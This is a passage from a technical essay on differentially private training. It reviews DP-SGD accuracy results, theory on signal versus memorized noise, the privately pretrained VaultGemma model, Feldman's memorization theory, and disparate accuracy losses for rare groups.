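Two years later, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, showed that much of the shortfall came from how people had been using DP-SGD. They trained a 40-layer network, although many researchers believed that large networks were unsuitable for DP-SGD because the total noise grows with the number of weights. They used very large batches and averaged the weights during training. They also computed each image's gradient over several altered copies of the image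 before clipping, which did not weaken the privacy guarantee because the copies count as one record.

The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 according to where the features came from.

| Source of the features | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned privately, small network (Tramèr and Boneh) | 3 | 59.2% |
| Designed by hand, small network on top (Tramèr and Boneh) | 3 | 69.3% |
| Learned privately, 40-layer network (De and colleagues) | 1 | 56.8% |
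| The same | 2 | 65.9% |
| The same | 4 | 73.5% |
| The same | 8 | 81.4% |
| Learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs without privacy (Tramèr and Boneh) | 2 | 92.7% |
| Learned from ImageNet without privacy, then private training (De and colleagues) | 1 | 94.7% |

Privately learned features can beat hand-designed ones, but the advantage is clear only at an ε of 3 or more. The highest accuracy comes at ε = 8, where the guarantee is weak. De and colleagues also found that gains in training accuracy usually carried over to new images, and that training worked best without other measures against overfitting. One would expect both results if DP-SGD already keeps the generalization gap small.

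ImageNet is much harder. De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 when they trained from random weights. With a network pretrained on four billion other images, they reached 86.7% at the same ε, close to the 88.5% of the same network fine-tuned without privacy.

Progress since then has been modest for networks trained from scratch. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, last extended in 2025, lists accuracies of 82.5% on CIFAR-10 and 39.2% on ImageNet as the best results without pretraining, both at ε = 8. With pretraining on ImageNet, the best result for CIFAR-10 is 96.7% at ε = 1. When the paper tested 11 recent techniques on datasets and architectures that their inventors had not used, only seven fully delivered the promised improvement, so small differences between the best results mean little.

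### Signal and noise in a two-layer network

Accuracy does not show what a network has stored in its weights. Some theorists therefore study small networks on artificial data, where they know exactly which part of each input indicates the label.

In the model that Ding and colleagues analyse, every input has two patches. One holds a fixed pattern, the signal, whose sign gives the label. The other holds random noise that is unrelated to the label and different in every input. Because the records share only the signal, a network that learns a noise patch is memorizing a single record. The model has no separate counterpart to a shortcut, such as a road that appears behind most of the cars, because a shortcut recurs across records and would count as signal.

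The network has two layers, and only the first one learns. Its filters respond to a patch with max(0, z)^q, where z measures how well the filter matches the patch and q is greater than 2. The weights of each filter are always a sum of four parts:

filter = starting weights + Γ · signal + Σ Φ_i · (noise patch of record i) − accumulated privacy noise,

with the signal and the noise patches scaled to a standard length. Γ shows how much of the signal the filter has learned, and Φ_i how much it has memorized of record i.

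Because of the power q, a filter that barely matches a pattern gets a tiny gradient from it and learns it slowly, while a filter that already matches it well learns it fast. The pattern that is furthest along early in training therefore tends to dominate.

The outcome depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the length of the signal divided by the typical length of a noise patch. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ordinary training on n records learns the signal if SNR^q · n is at least 1. A large n helps because the signal recurs in every record, while each noise patch occurs only once. Private training also requires SNR · nε to be at least 1.

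This further condition is the stricter one only if ε is below SNR^(q−1), which is 0.36 for q = 3 and an SNR of 0.6. Ding and colleagues used these values in a simulation, and the results fit the formula well. At ε = 5 and ε = 1, the private network learned the signal much as an ordinary one did. At ε = 0.2, memorized noise no longer stayed below the signal. Raising the SNR to 3 let the private network learn the signal again at ε = 0.2.

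According to the formula, if the SNR is below 1, the privacy condition adds no further requirement at ε = 1 or above. If the SNR is above 1, any dataset of reasonable size meets both conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a private network would lag on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

Ding and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to the training photographs and leaving the test photographs clean. Accuracy fell as they added noise, and it fell further at small ε. Training on noisy photographs and testing on clean ones would lower any network's accuracy, so only the larger drop at small ε is relevant to their theory.

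### Can a private network memorize noise?

Their other main theorem, which is more surprising, shows that when the SNR is so low that ordinary training memorizes the noise patches, private training memorizes them too, at least for ε of 1 or more. The training loss approaches zero, while the loss on new inputs stays above a constant, whatever the values of n and ε. The simulation at an SNR of 0.2 showed the same pattern, and in some filters the noise added for privacy increased the memorization.

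This theorem is hard to reconcile with the bound that expected error on new data is at most e^ε times expected training error. Under that bound, for a fixed ε and a negligible δ, no DP learner can drive its training error to zero while its error on new inputs stays above a positive constant.

Ding and colleagues leave out gradient clipping, and they prove privacy only with high probability over datasets drawn from their artificial distribution. Their result therefore better describes gradient descent with some added noise than training with a certified small ε. It is still useful for showing that adding noise to gradients does not ensure that a network learns what its records share.

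### What the noise leaves behind

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) compares the signal with a different kind of noise, the noise that training adds for privacy. Its feature-to-noise ratio is the length of a feature divided by σ_n, the standard deviation of that noise. In the paper's model, each of two classes has a common feature and a rare one, and the features may differ in length. A short feature represents something faint or small in the image. The network uses the ordinary ReLU response, max(0, z), and the analysis includes clipping.

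They prove an upper bound on the loss for each group of inputs, where a group is one class with one of its two features. The bound has three terms. One shrinks exponentially as training proceeds, and another shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The remaining term, which they call the privacy protection error, is proportional to

1 / (Λ · γ · F),

where γ is the group's share of the training data and F its feature-to-noise ratio. Λ is a clipping factor, C / (feature length + typical length of the noise patch), and is smaller for groups with long gradients, which lose more to clipping.

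More training does not remove this error. For a fixed ε, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the privacy protection error grows with the square root of that number. Private training therefore has a best stopping point, after which further steps make the network worse.

In Xu and Chen's simulation, the strongest group had a feature of length 4 and made up 44% of the data, while the weakest had a feature of length 0.5 and made up 11%. With these values, the formula's privacy term is about 13 times as large for the weakest group as for the strongest. As predicted, the simulated losses generally rose with the noise and were lower for groups with longer features, and the differences between groups widened.

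Xu and Chen also give a lower bound on the expected loss. It contains a term proportional to 1/(γF²), so in their model the loss does rise when features are rare and faint, which an upper bound alone would not prove. Both bounds assume that the batch is a fixed fraction of the dataset, that every feature is long compared with the noise in the data and in the gradients, and that the loss on every example always stays above some positive constant, which builds some failure into the model from the start.

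Their experiments with real images, at ε = 3, agree with the theory but do not isolate the effect of privacy. To weaken the features, they added a border around each image and shrank it back to the original size. With the widest border, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. To make a class rare, they cut the number of fives in MNIST from 3,000 to 100 and kept 3,000 of every other digit. Accuracy on fives fell from 97% to 71%. Smaller objects and fewer examples make any classifier worse, and Xu and Chen report no figures for ordinary training on the same images.

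Most of the digits the private network misclassified were badly written. This fits the claim that noise does the most harm to unusual examples within a class, though an ordinary network is also most likely to misclassify badly written digits.

### Random components in the weights

The noise that DP-SGD adds to the weights builds up over training and remains afterward. Most directions in a large weight space have nothing to do with the classes, so the finished filters contain random components that respond to meaningless patterns.

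On ordinary images these responses largely cancel. An attacker can choose a small change to the image that lines up with the random components, and can then shift the network's answer without altering anything a person would notice. Xu and Chen's bound on the loss under attack accordingly has an additional term, proportional to

ζ · (T·C/m + √(T·d)·σ_n/m + √d·σ_0),

where ζ is the size of the permitted change, T the number of steps, d the dimension of a patch, m the number of filters per class and σ_0 the spread of the starting weights. (A factor that depends on how one measures the size of the change is left out here.)

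Only the middle part of this expression comes from the privacy noise, and the T·C/m part grows faster during training than the noise part does. There is no matching lower bound, so the theorem shows how private training could make a network more vulnerable to attacks but doesn't prove that it must. In the simulation, added noise increased the loss under attack for some groups but not others.

With real images, the private MNIST network's accuracy under attack fell from 95% on the original digits to 1% on those with the widest border. The private CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack was only 3% even without a border. A digit that fills less of the picture is easier to disturb whatever the training method, so these results again have to be compared with those from ordinary training.

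If random components are the problem, one remedy is to add noise to fewer weights. Xu and Chen froze the least important weights in three early rounds of training, with a pruning rate of 77%. At ε = 1, accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.1% to 96.7%.

### A case in which the noise helps

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite result in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*. On artificial data almost identical to Ding and colleagues', they prove that ordinary gradient descent can fit its training data perfectly and still misclassify at least 11% of new inputs, while gradient descent with privacy noise misclassifies at most 1%.

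The difference lies in how the filters respond to a match. In this network, the response is a power of the match below a small threshold κ, as in Ding and colleagues' model, and linear above it. Below the threshold the response is almost flat, so a filter that starts with a weak match to the signal hardly learns it. Ordinary training then memorizes the noise patches, which are much longer than the signal and get a head start. Privacy noise moves the filters at random, and enough of it pushes at least one filter for each pattern over the threshold. From there the signal grows at full speed, with every record contributing to it, while each noise patch is reinforced only by its own record.

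Repetition can make up for a weak signal only within limits. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Shi and colleagues need 1/SNR to lie between n^(1/q) and √n, which for 1,000 records and q = 3 means between 10 and about 32. Below this range ordinary training also succeeds. Their simulation used 1,000 records and three levels of noise in the data:

| 1/SNR | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with privacy noise |
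|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 13 | 95% | 100% |
| 22 | 75% | 95% |

These results match the theory closely, although the simulation is far outside the theorem's conditions. With 100 filters, the theorem would require a patch dimension above 10^14, but the simulation used 2,000. The privacy guarantee was also weak. By Shi and colleagues' formula, with δ = 0.00001 and the noisiest data, ε reaches about 10 after ten steps and 42 after 100. The simulation supports the idea that some noise helps a network escape a poor start, but it doesn't show that a strong DP guarantee does.

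Ding and colleagues' theorem on memorization covers the same range of weak signals as Shi and colleagues' result, with 1/SNR above n^(1/q), but reaches the opposite conclusion. Ding and colleagues use a response curve that never becomes linear and starting weights that already match the noise patches better than the signal, so the privacy noise does not change which of the two the network learns. Shi and colleagues choose a very low threshold and enough privacy noise to carry the signal across it, then stop training early.

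Xu and Chen attribute their disagreement with Shi and colleagues to dimension. They study moderate dimensions, where noise can damage features, while Shi and colleagues' favourable result holds in very high ones. Xu and Chen's response curve also matters, because a ReLU has full slope for any positive match and so has no flat region there that noise could help a filter escape. Shi and colleagues also have only one feature, shared by all records, so there are no rare groups that could lose out.

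None of these theorems shows what happens in a deep network. Shi and colleagues' case does seem unusual, though, because in the image experiments accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises steadily as ε grows and the noise falls.

### A language model trained privately from the start

VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights that Google released in September 2025, is the largest test so far of features learned entirely under DP. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

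Each such record is a sequence of fixed length, not a document or a person. Google packed its texts into these sequences, so one sequence may hold several short documents, and a long document may fill many sequences. The sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate record. For seven sequences changed together, the group guarantee is ε = 14, which allows outcome probabilities to differ by a factor of about 1.2 million. Because the guarantee protects sequences rather than pieces of information, it puts no meaningful limit on the influence of a fact that appears on thousands of web pages. This is desirable for learning general knowledge.

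The value of δ is less strict than it looks. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would fill about 12.7 billion sequences (n), so δ is roughly 1/n rather than far below it.

Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences. The noise in each step had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. A typical sequence took part in about four steps, so its total push in any direction was at most about four times the limit. Over the whole run, the noise in that direction added up to about 194 times the limit. A pattern found in one sequence out of 1,000 could have a total push of over 50 million times the limit, again assuming steps of equal size. At this scale, DP-SGD separates what many records share from what only one contains by a wide margin.

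Such large batches require a lot of computation, and the best way to use a fixed amount of it is different from that in ordinary training. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the noise makes training less stable and so changes the usual scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the length of its training. The private version predicts loss from the ratio of noise to batch size, along with model size and the number of steps.

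To fit these laws, the team trained a small set of models for each of many combinations of size and noise. For each combination, they estimated the best learning rate from seven runs at different rates. They then used five runs of different lengths to fit a curve L = E + A/T^α, where L is the loss after T steps and E is the level it would approach with endless training. The fitted laws predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%. Based on the laws, the team also shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, because shorter sequences made larger batches feasible.

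VaultGemma's results are comparable to those of an older generation of models. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of a non-private Google model of the same size and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
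| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma differs from Gemma 3 in more than privacy, because it uses the data and training recipe of the earlier Gemma 2. Their scores are still suggestive. VaultGemma nearly matches Gemma 3 on social situations but scores less than a third as much on trivia, which depends on individual facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found that VaultGemma's texts had lower average scores for factual accuracy than Gemma 3's, at 43% against 52% on AI topics and 40% against 50% on science topics.

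Google tested for memorization by giving the model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and checking whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did so on about a million passages, even when differences of up to 10% were allowed. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some passages. The test detects only near-copies, so a model could pass it and still have kept a rare fact in other words.

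VaultGemma appears to have had no successor in 2026. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses it as the example of a model pretrained with DP.

### Why private fine-tuning is not a test

Developers build most high-accuracy private models by pretraining a network on public data without differential privacy, then fine-tuning it on sensitive data with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records. The *VaultGemma* report points out that private fine-tuning does not erase anything the network memorized earlier.

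In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment that reached 92.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, a network first learned features from ImageNet without labels and without differential privacy. DP-SGD then used CIFAR-10 to train only a linear classifier, which sets the weight of each feature. Changing one CIFAR-10 image can therefore barely affect those weights, but no ε limits how much changing one ImageNet photograph could, in principle, alter the features themselves.

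Fine-tuning that also adjusts the deeper layers can change the features somewhat. But a pretrained network starts with a low loss and needs few steps, which is why fine-tuning works so well under DP. The wide gap between De and colleagues' ImageNet results with and without pretraining gives an idea of how much pretraining contributes.

Xu and Chen show that how much pretraining helps depends on how closely the two datasets match. In their theory, the bound on the loss after fine-tuning rises with the angle between the old features and the new ones, and a large enough angle can make pretraining worse than none. To test this, they pretrained networks on upright pictures and fine-tuned them privately on rotated ones. For the larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell from 91% without rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. This drop suggests that private fine-tuning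 can't easily build new features. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, in a 2024 position paper that Xu and Chen cite, warn that popular benchmarks hide this weakness because their public and private images are so similar.

A model of this kind may well have concepts that people share, but its success is little evidence of whether single-record insensitivity produced them. It does show that choosing among existing concepts uses far less data and privacy budget than forming them. The argument about word learning was similar, in that a child does most of the learning before hearing the word.

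Pretraining on artificial images can separate the two steps. The survey of private methods lists a network by Tang and colleagues that first learned from images generated by random processes and then reached 72.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. De and colleagues' network, which started from random weights, reached 56.8% at the same ε. The artificial images included no photographs, so whatever Tang and colleagues' network learned about real objects came from private training. Like the ScatterNet, it began with general-purpose features that no real record had influenced. Even in VaultGemma, Google built one small part, the vocabulary of word fragments, without privacy.

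## Which concepts are lost when no single example may matter?

VaultGemma trailed a non-private model of the same size most on trivia, where an answer may depend on only a few training records. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a general reason to expect such losses. Natural data contain many rare types, and a training set often has only one example of each. A learner that ignores single examples will misclassify many of these types, even if its training method is otherwise good.

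### A thousand types seen once

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subtypes, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. The frequency of each subtype is unknown in advance, and the learner cannot predict the label for some subtypes without training on an example of them.

Suppose 1,000 subtypes appear exactly once each in a training set of 10,000 examples and also make up a tenth of new data. There are ten equally likely labels, and the label of one subtype gives no information about the label of another. A learner that copies the label from each subtype's one example can classify all 1,000 subtypes correctly. If no single example may change its predictions, the learner has to guess the labels of these subtypes, and it is wrong nine times out of ten. This adds nine percentage points to its error on new data.

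Differential privacy allows a single example to have some effect. Feldman proves that, for a subtype with one example, a private learner's chance of giving the right label is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it, plus δ. With ten labels and a negligible δ, this limit is 11% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1, so the subtypes still add at least 8.9 and 7.3 points to the error, respectively. Above ε = 2.3, the theorem no longer implies any loss. Group privacy loosens the limit for subtypes with more examples. At ε = 0.1, ten examples raise it from 11% to 27%, and 24 remove the limit entirely.

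Feldman's central point is that a learner cannot memorize selectively, because it cannot know which single examples are worth memorizing. In one of his examples, half of the population consists of atypical subtypes with a frequency of 1/n each, and the other half of outliers with a frequency of 1/n² each. In a sample of n = 10,000, about 1,800 atypical subtypes and 5,000 outliers appear exactly once. Each of these subtypes will turn up again about once in 10,000 new examples, while an outlier will practically never return. Because all 6,800 examples look equally rare in the sample, the learner has to memorize the outliers as well to get the benefit of memorizing the subtypes.

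The loss depends on how much of the population belongs to subtypes with a frequency near 1/n. Feldman calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subtypes, 50,000 examples and two labels, the best possible learner has an error of 8.5%, and guessing on the subtypes seen once adds about 4 percentage points. If every subtype is either much more common or much rarer than 1/n, ignoring single examples adds almost no error. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets.

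The theory also assumes that learning one example changes the learner's answers for the rest of its subtype. Exact repeats of a photograph are rare, so memorizing one helps only if the learner also applies its label to similar photographs. Feldman proves that this happens for certain linear classifiers with many input dimensions, and argues that it is likely for deep networks.

### The memorization score

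Feldman defines how much an algorithm A memorizes the label of record i, with input x_i and label y_i, in a dataset S:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[A trained on S predicts y_i for x_i] − Pr[A trained on S without record i predicts y_i for x_i].

If models label a photograph correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 20% when it is not, the photograph's memorization score is 0.75. A typical photograph scores close to zero, because models can learn to label it from the other examples.

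The average score over all records and datasets is almost equal to the generalization gap. The DP bound on that gap also limits each record's score to 0.46 at ε = 1 if δ is negligible.

Measuring the score directly would require retraining many times without each record, which means millions of training runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Every run provides evidence about every image, since the image was either in the subset or not. With 4,000 runs, each image is in about 2,800 of the subsets and absent from about 1,200. Comparing the two groups of networks estimates the image's score to within about 0.02. This estimates the average score over random subsets, not the score for the full dataset.

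The experiments used 4,000 runs each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for training images that helped the network recognize a particular test image. They selected pairs from the same class in which the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 points.

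| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Test images influenced by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.3% of the test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.9%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.9%) | 1,298 |

For CIFAR-100, they removed the training images in these pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, and retrained 100 times. Average test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72% to 45%, and this drop accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The theory predicts this if each memorized example helps with its own rare subtype and little else.

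Some of the pairs are artefacts of data collection. When a training image raised accuracy on another image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But over 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs showed similar but separate scenes.

The memorized examples also affected the network's internal features. Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features, and retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then had a memorization score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The features had already placed the unusual images near others of their class. Limiting memorization may therefore change a network's concepts, in the alignment sense, as well as the labels it attaches to them.

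### Evidence since 2020

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) study a linear model whose inputs each contain a few features, some of them very rare. They prove that the model can learn most features that appear only once and make good predictions when several of them occur together for the first time, although errors in the labels add up.

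In one experiment, networks were trained to add the values of three handwritten digits. The training data included some unfamiliar characters that each appeared exactly once. A network that processed the three images separately could handle new combinations of two such characters if it had memorized its training data. Networks did significantly worse if a heavy penalty on large weights kept them from memorizing, or if they took in all three images as one. The penalty has a similar effect on single examples to DP, though it is not DP itself.

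For language models, researchers use a version of the score called counterfactual memorization, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) defines as the difference in average accuracy on a text between models that trained on it and models that did not. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that computing it takes a lot of compute because models must be retrained. *TRAP* (2026) shows that two models trained on complementary halves of the data give an estimate that is right on average but noisy. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) compared four languages and found scores near zero for most texts, with a tail of strongly memorized ones in English and Italian. These scores show which texts a model memorizes, but not whether memorizing them helps with other texts.

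*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* tested how often a fact must recur before a private model learns it. The researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times.

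This loss is far greater than the definition of DP requires. When 60 records change together, a guarantee of ε = 13 weakens to ε = 780, which rules out almost nothing. The noise of DP-SGD prevented the learning in this experiment. A larger dataset with larger batches should need fewer repetitions relative to its size.

Private models may also fill the gaps with false statements. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, then asked it to write articles on the same AI topics. An automated check compared its claims with the original articles. Without privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. At ε = 8, 31.6% were correct, about the same as the 32.9% before fine-tuning. Human raters compared the non-private model with one at ε = 16 and also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

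### Unequal losses between groups

If private training loses rare types, groups with few examples should lose more accuracy than others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested this in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* by cutting the number of eights in MNIST from 5,851 to 500. They included ordinary training for comparison, which Xu and Chen did not do in their similar test with fives. Ordinary training classified 97% of eights and 99% of twos correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on eights but only to 98% on twos.

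Clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on eights only to 93%. A batch of 256 images contained two or three eights, and their gradients were large because the network classified them poorly. Unclipped, these gradients were large enough to overcome the noise, and even clipped gradients could gradually correct the network when there was no noise. When clipping and noise were combined, clipping reduced the average gradient for eights from over 100 to 1, about the size of the noise.

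The same pattern appeared in other tasks. Private training reduced accuracy more on darker-skinned faces when these made up 500 of 30,000 training images, and on tweets in African-American English when these made up 1,000 of 61,000. A private language model trained on Reddit posts was biased toward very common words.

These groups are much larger than the single examples in Feldman's theorem. A guarantee of ε = 6.23 for one image places no meaningful limit on how much 500 images together can change the model, so DP itself does not require the model to lose accuracy on eights. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) also concludes that group privacy is too weak to explain such losses. It reports better accuracy on the worst-performing class when the clipping limit adapts during training but cannot fall below a set minimum.

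Some inequality would remain even with the best possible private learner. Feldman compares two groups that each consist of 5,000 subtypes, one with 50,000 examples and the other with 10,000. With ten classes and ε = 1.8, his lower bound on the added error is about 1.5 points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller one. The bound is higher for the smaller group because more of its subtypes appear only once.

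Researchers disagree about how much of the inequality better training can remove. De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that it arises mainly when researchers reuse settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for non-private training. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on six datasets at ε = 5. With the reused settings, DP-SGD widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of the datasets. Choosing settings for private training improved overall accuracy on all six, but it narrowed the gap on only two of those four and eliminated the added inequality on only one. The results also varied with the measure of performance, and de Oliveira and colleagues had not used accuracy. Testing many settings on the private data also weakens the privacy guarantee unless the privacy accounting includes those tests.

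Pretraining on public data gives better results. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, pretrained a network on 14 million public photographs and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays at ε = 8. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 89.2% with private fine-tuning and 90.0% with non-private fine-tuning. On a second set of X-rays, differences between groups defined by age, sex and race were not systematically larger in the private model. But as in other cases of private fine-tuning, the network learned its general visual features without privacy.

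The inequality has therefore shrunk in some settings but not disappeared. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) still cites several studies in which DP-SGD widened accuracy gaps for underrepresented groups.

### Are rare examples just noise?

Someone who wants clean concepts might welcome some of these losses, because if rare examples are mostly noise, ignoring them leaves what a class has in common. Some evidence supports this view. The highly memorized images that Feldman and Zhang inspected included mislabelled and ambiguous ones, as well as unusual but valid ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, adds that some memorized examples don't significantly affect any test example.

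The CIFAR-100 experiment, however, shows that many of the memorized examples are useful and not just noise. Removing the memorized examples, about 2% of the training images, reduced accuracy by 2.5 points.

Memorizing a doubtful label can even be the best choice. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a subtype's only example has a label with a 90% chance of being right. Copying that label for the subtype is right 90% of the time, while guessing is right 50% of the time. If the label has only a 60% chance of being right, the advantage is much smaller, and a learner that copies labels with a high error rate may do worse than one that ignores them. If a subtype has hundreds of correctly labelled examples, they outweigh one wrong label, and a good learner ignores the wrong label with or without privacy.

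Whether removing rare cases makes a concept cleaner depends on what the concept is used for. If the only hairless dog is removed from a dataset, a description of dogs' general properties hardly changes, but a rule for deciding which animals are dogs may fail on every hairless dog. Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that a rare example can be more than an exception to a rule, because a feature learned from it can be useful in new combinations. People also use individual examples, since they can learn a word from a few.

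### Errors, private facts and rare cases

One record in a large set of captioned photographs might show a cat with the caption "dog". Another might have a caption that reveals a patient's diagnosis. A third might be the only picture of a hairless dog, correctly labelled. A good learner should reject the wrong label, avoid revealing the diagnosis and learn that some dogs have no hair.

Single-record insensitivity treats all three cases alike because the information in each comes from one record, and the definition of DP takes no account of whether that record is true, sensitive or useful. Repetition changes the outcome in all three cases. If thousands of captions repeat the diagnosis, or annotators regularly mistake one breed of cat for a dog, a private learner can pick up the secret or the error as easily as it learns about hairless dogs from thousands of pictures.

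Telling these cases apart requires further information. A second annotator can catch a wrong label, and more pictures can confirm a rare breed. For private facts, *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) describes selective DP, which applies DP-SGD only to the sensitive parts of a record. Someone must first identify those parts. Feldman suggests giving some groups a weaker privacy guarantee where the gain in accuracy justifies the risk.

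Even then, a learner may be unable to separate a rare type from the details of its only example. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) measure how many bits a learner must retain about its examples beyond what describes the type itself. The learner is given n examples with d attributes each and must distinguish members of a cluster from a background population. Feldman et al. relate this to language models, which have to recognize many rare kinds of context from a few examples.

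For clusters that follow a normal distribution, any accurate learner provably must retain at least on the order of d/n excess bits, where d is the number of attributes and n is the number of examples from the cluster. With 10,000 attributes, that is roughly 10,000 bits for one example and 1,000 for ten, ignoring constant factors. The number falls much faster, as d/4^n, if certain attributes are identical across the cluster and the rest are random. A learner cannot tell from one example which attributes are fixed, but after five examples most of the random ones have varied, and it needs only about ten excess bits.

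## Are the concepts that remain the ones people use?

A private learner loses many rare cases, but what it keeps may be closer to the concepts people share. Every learner can find what thousands of examples of horses have in common, but details such as a grey pony or a certain riding school belong to one person's experience. A learner that cannot use those details should be left with only the common features, and people presumably built their own concepts from those features too.

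In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) found some evidence that the concepts that remain are the ones people use. They trained image classifiers with DP-SGD at a series of ε values and ranked each image by the smallest ε at which the private models reliably classified it correctly, so images still classified correctly under heavy noise ranked as typical of their class. They also showed 400 people grids of nine random images from one class, such as handwritten sevens, and asked for the best or the worst example. People mostly chose low-ranked images as the worst and higher-ranked ones as the best.

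Four other rankings that did not use DP also agreed with people's choices, so the match is not specific to privacy. One of these measured how much an image must change before a model misclassifies it. The private ranking also departs from human judgement in places. It put every handwritten 1 with serifs near the bottom, although people read these easily and other rankings rated them well represented. A ranking of this kind also identifies typical horses but not the features a model uses to recognize them.

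### The photographer's tag

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images, have a source tag, which is text near the edge of the picture. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) that one classifier relied on this tag. They computed heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed to the answer, and for some horse pictures the heatmap highlighted the text instead of the animal. Cutting out the tag made the evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The classifier had still scored very well on test images from the same collection.

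Insensitivity to single records does not stop a model from learning a shortcut, such as identifying horses by a tag on the photograph. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 horse photographs, 200 of them tagged, and 9,000 other photographs without tags. Removing one tagged photograph leaves tags only on horses and lowers the share of horses with a tag from 20% to 19.9%. A private count of the tagged horses at ε = 1 would have noise of about 1.4, so a private learner can learn that a tag means "horse" almost as reliably as an ordinary one.

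Much stronger privacy would not help either. At ε = 0.01 for one photograph, the group guarantee for all 200 tagged photographs is ε = 2, which still allows them to raise the probability of learning the rule from 10% to 74%. The outcome could differ if one photographer had taken all the tagged photographs and the designer treated each photographer's work as a single record.

The tag would also pass the redundancy test for natural latents. Let each observation be a random group of 100 horse photographs. A typical group contains about 20 tags, and the chance that a group has none is about two in ten billion. A learner can therefore tell from any group that horse photographs in this collection often have tags, and dropping one group loses nothing. This regularity is a fact about the photographs, not about horses. People who have seen horses in fields make different predictions from a learner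 that knows only this collection, so the theorem on translation gives no reason to expect them to share its concept.

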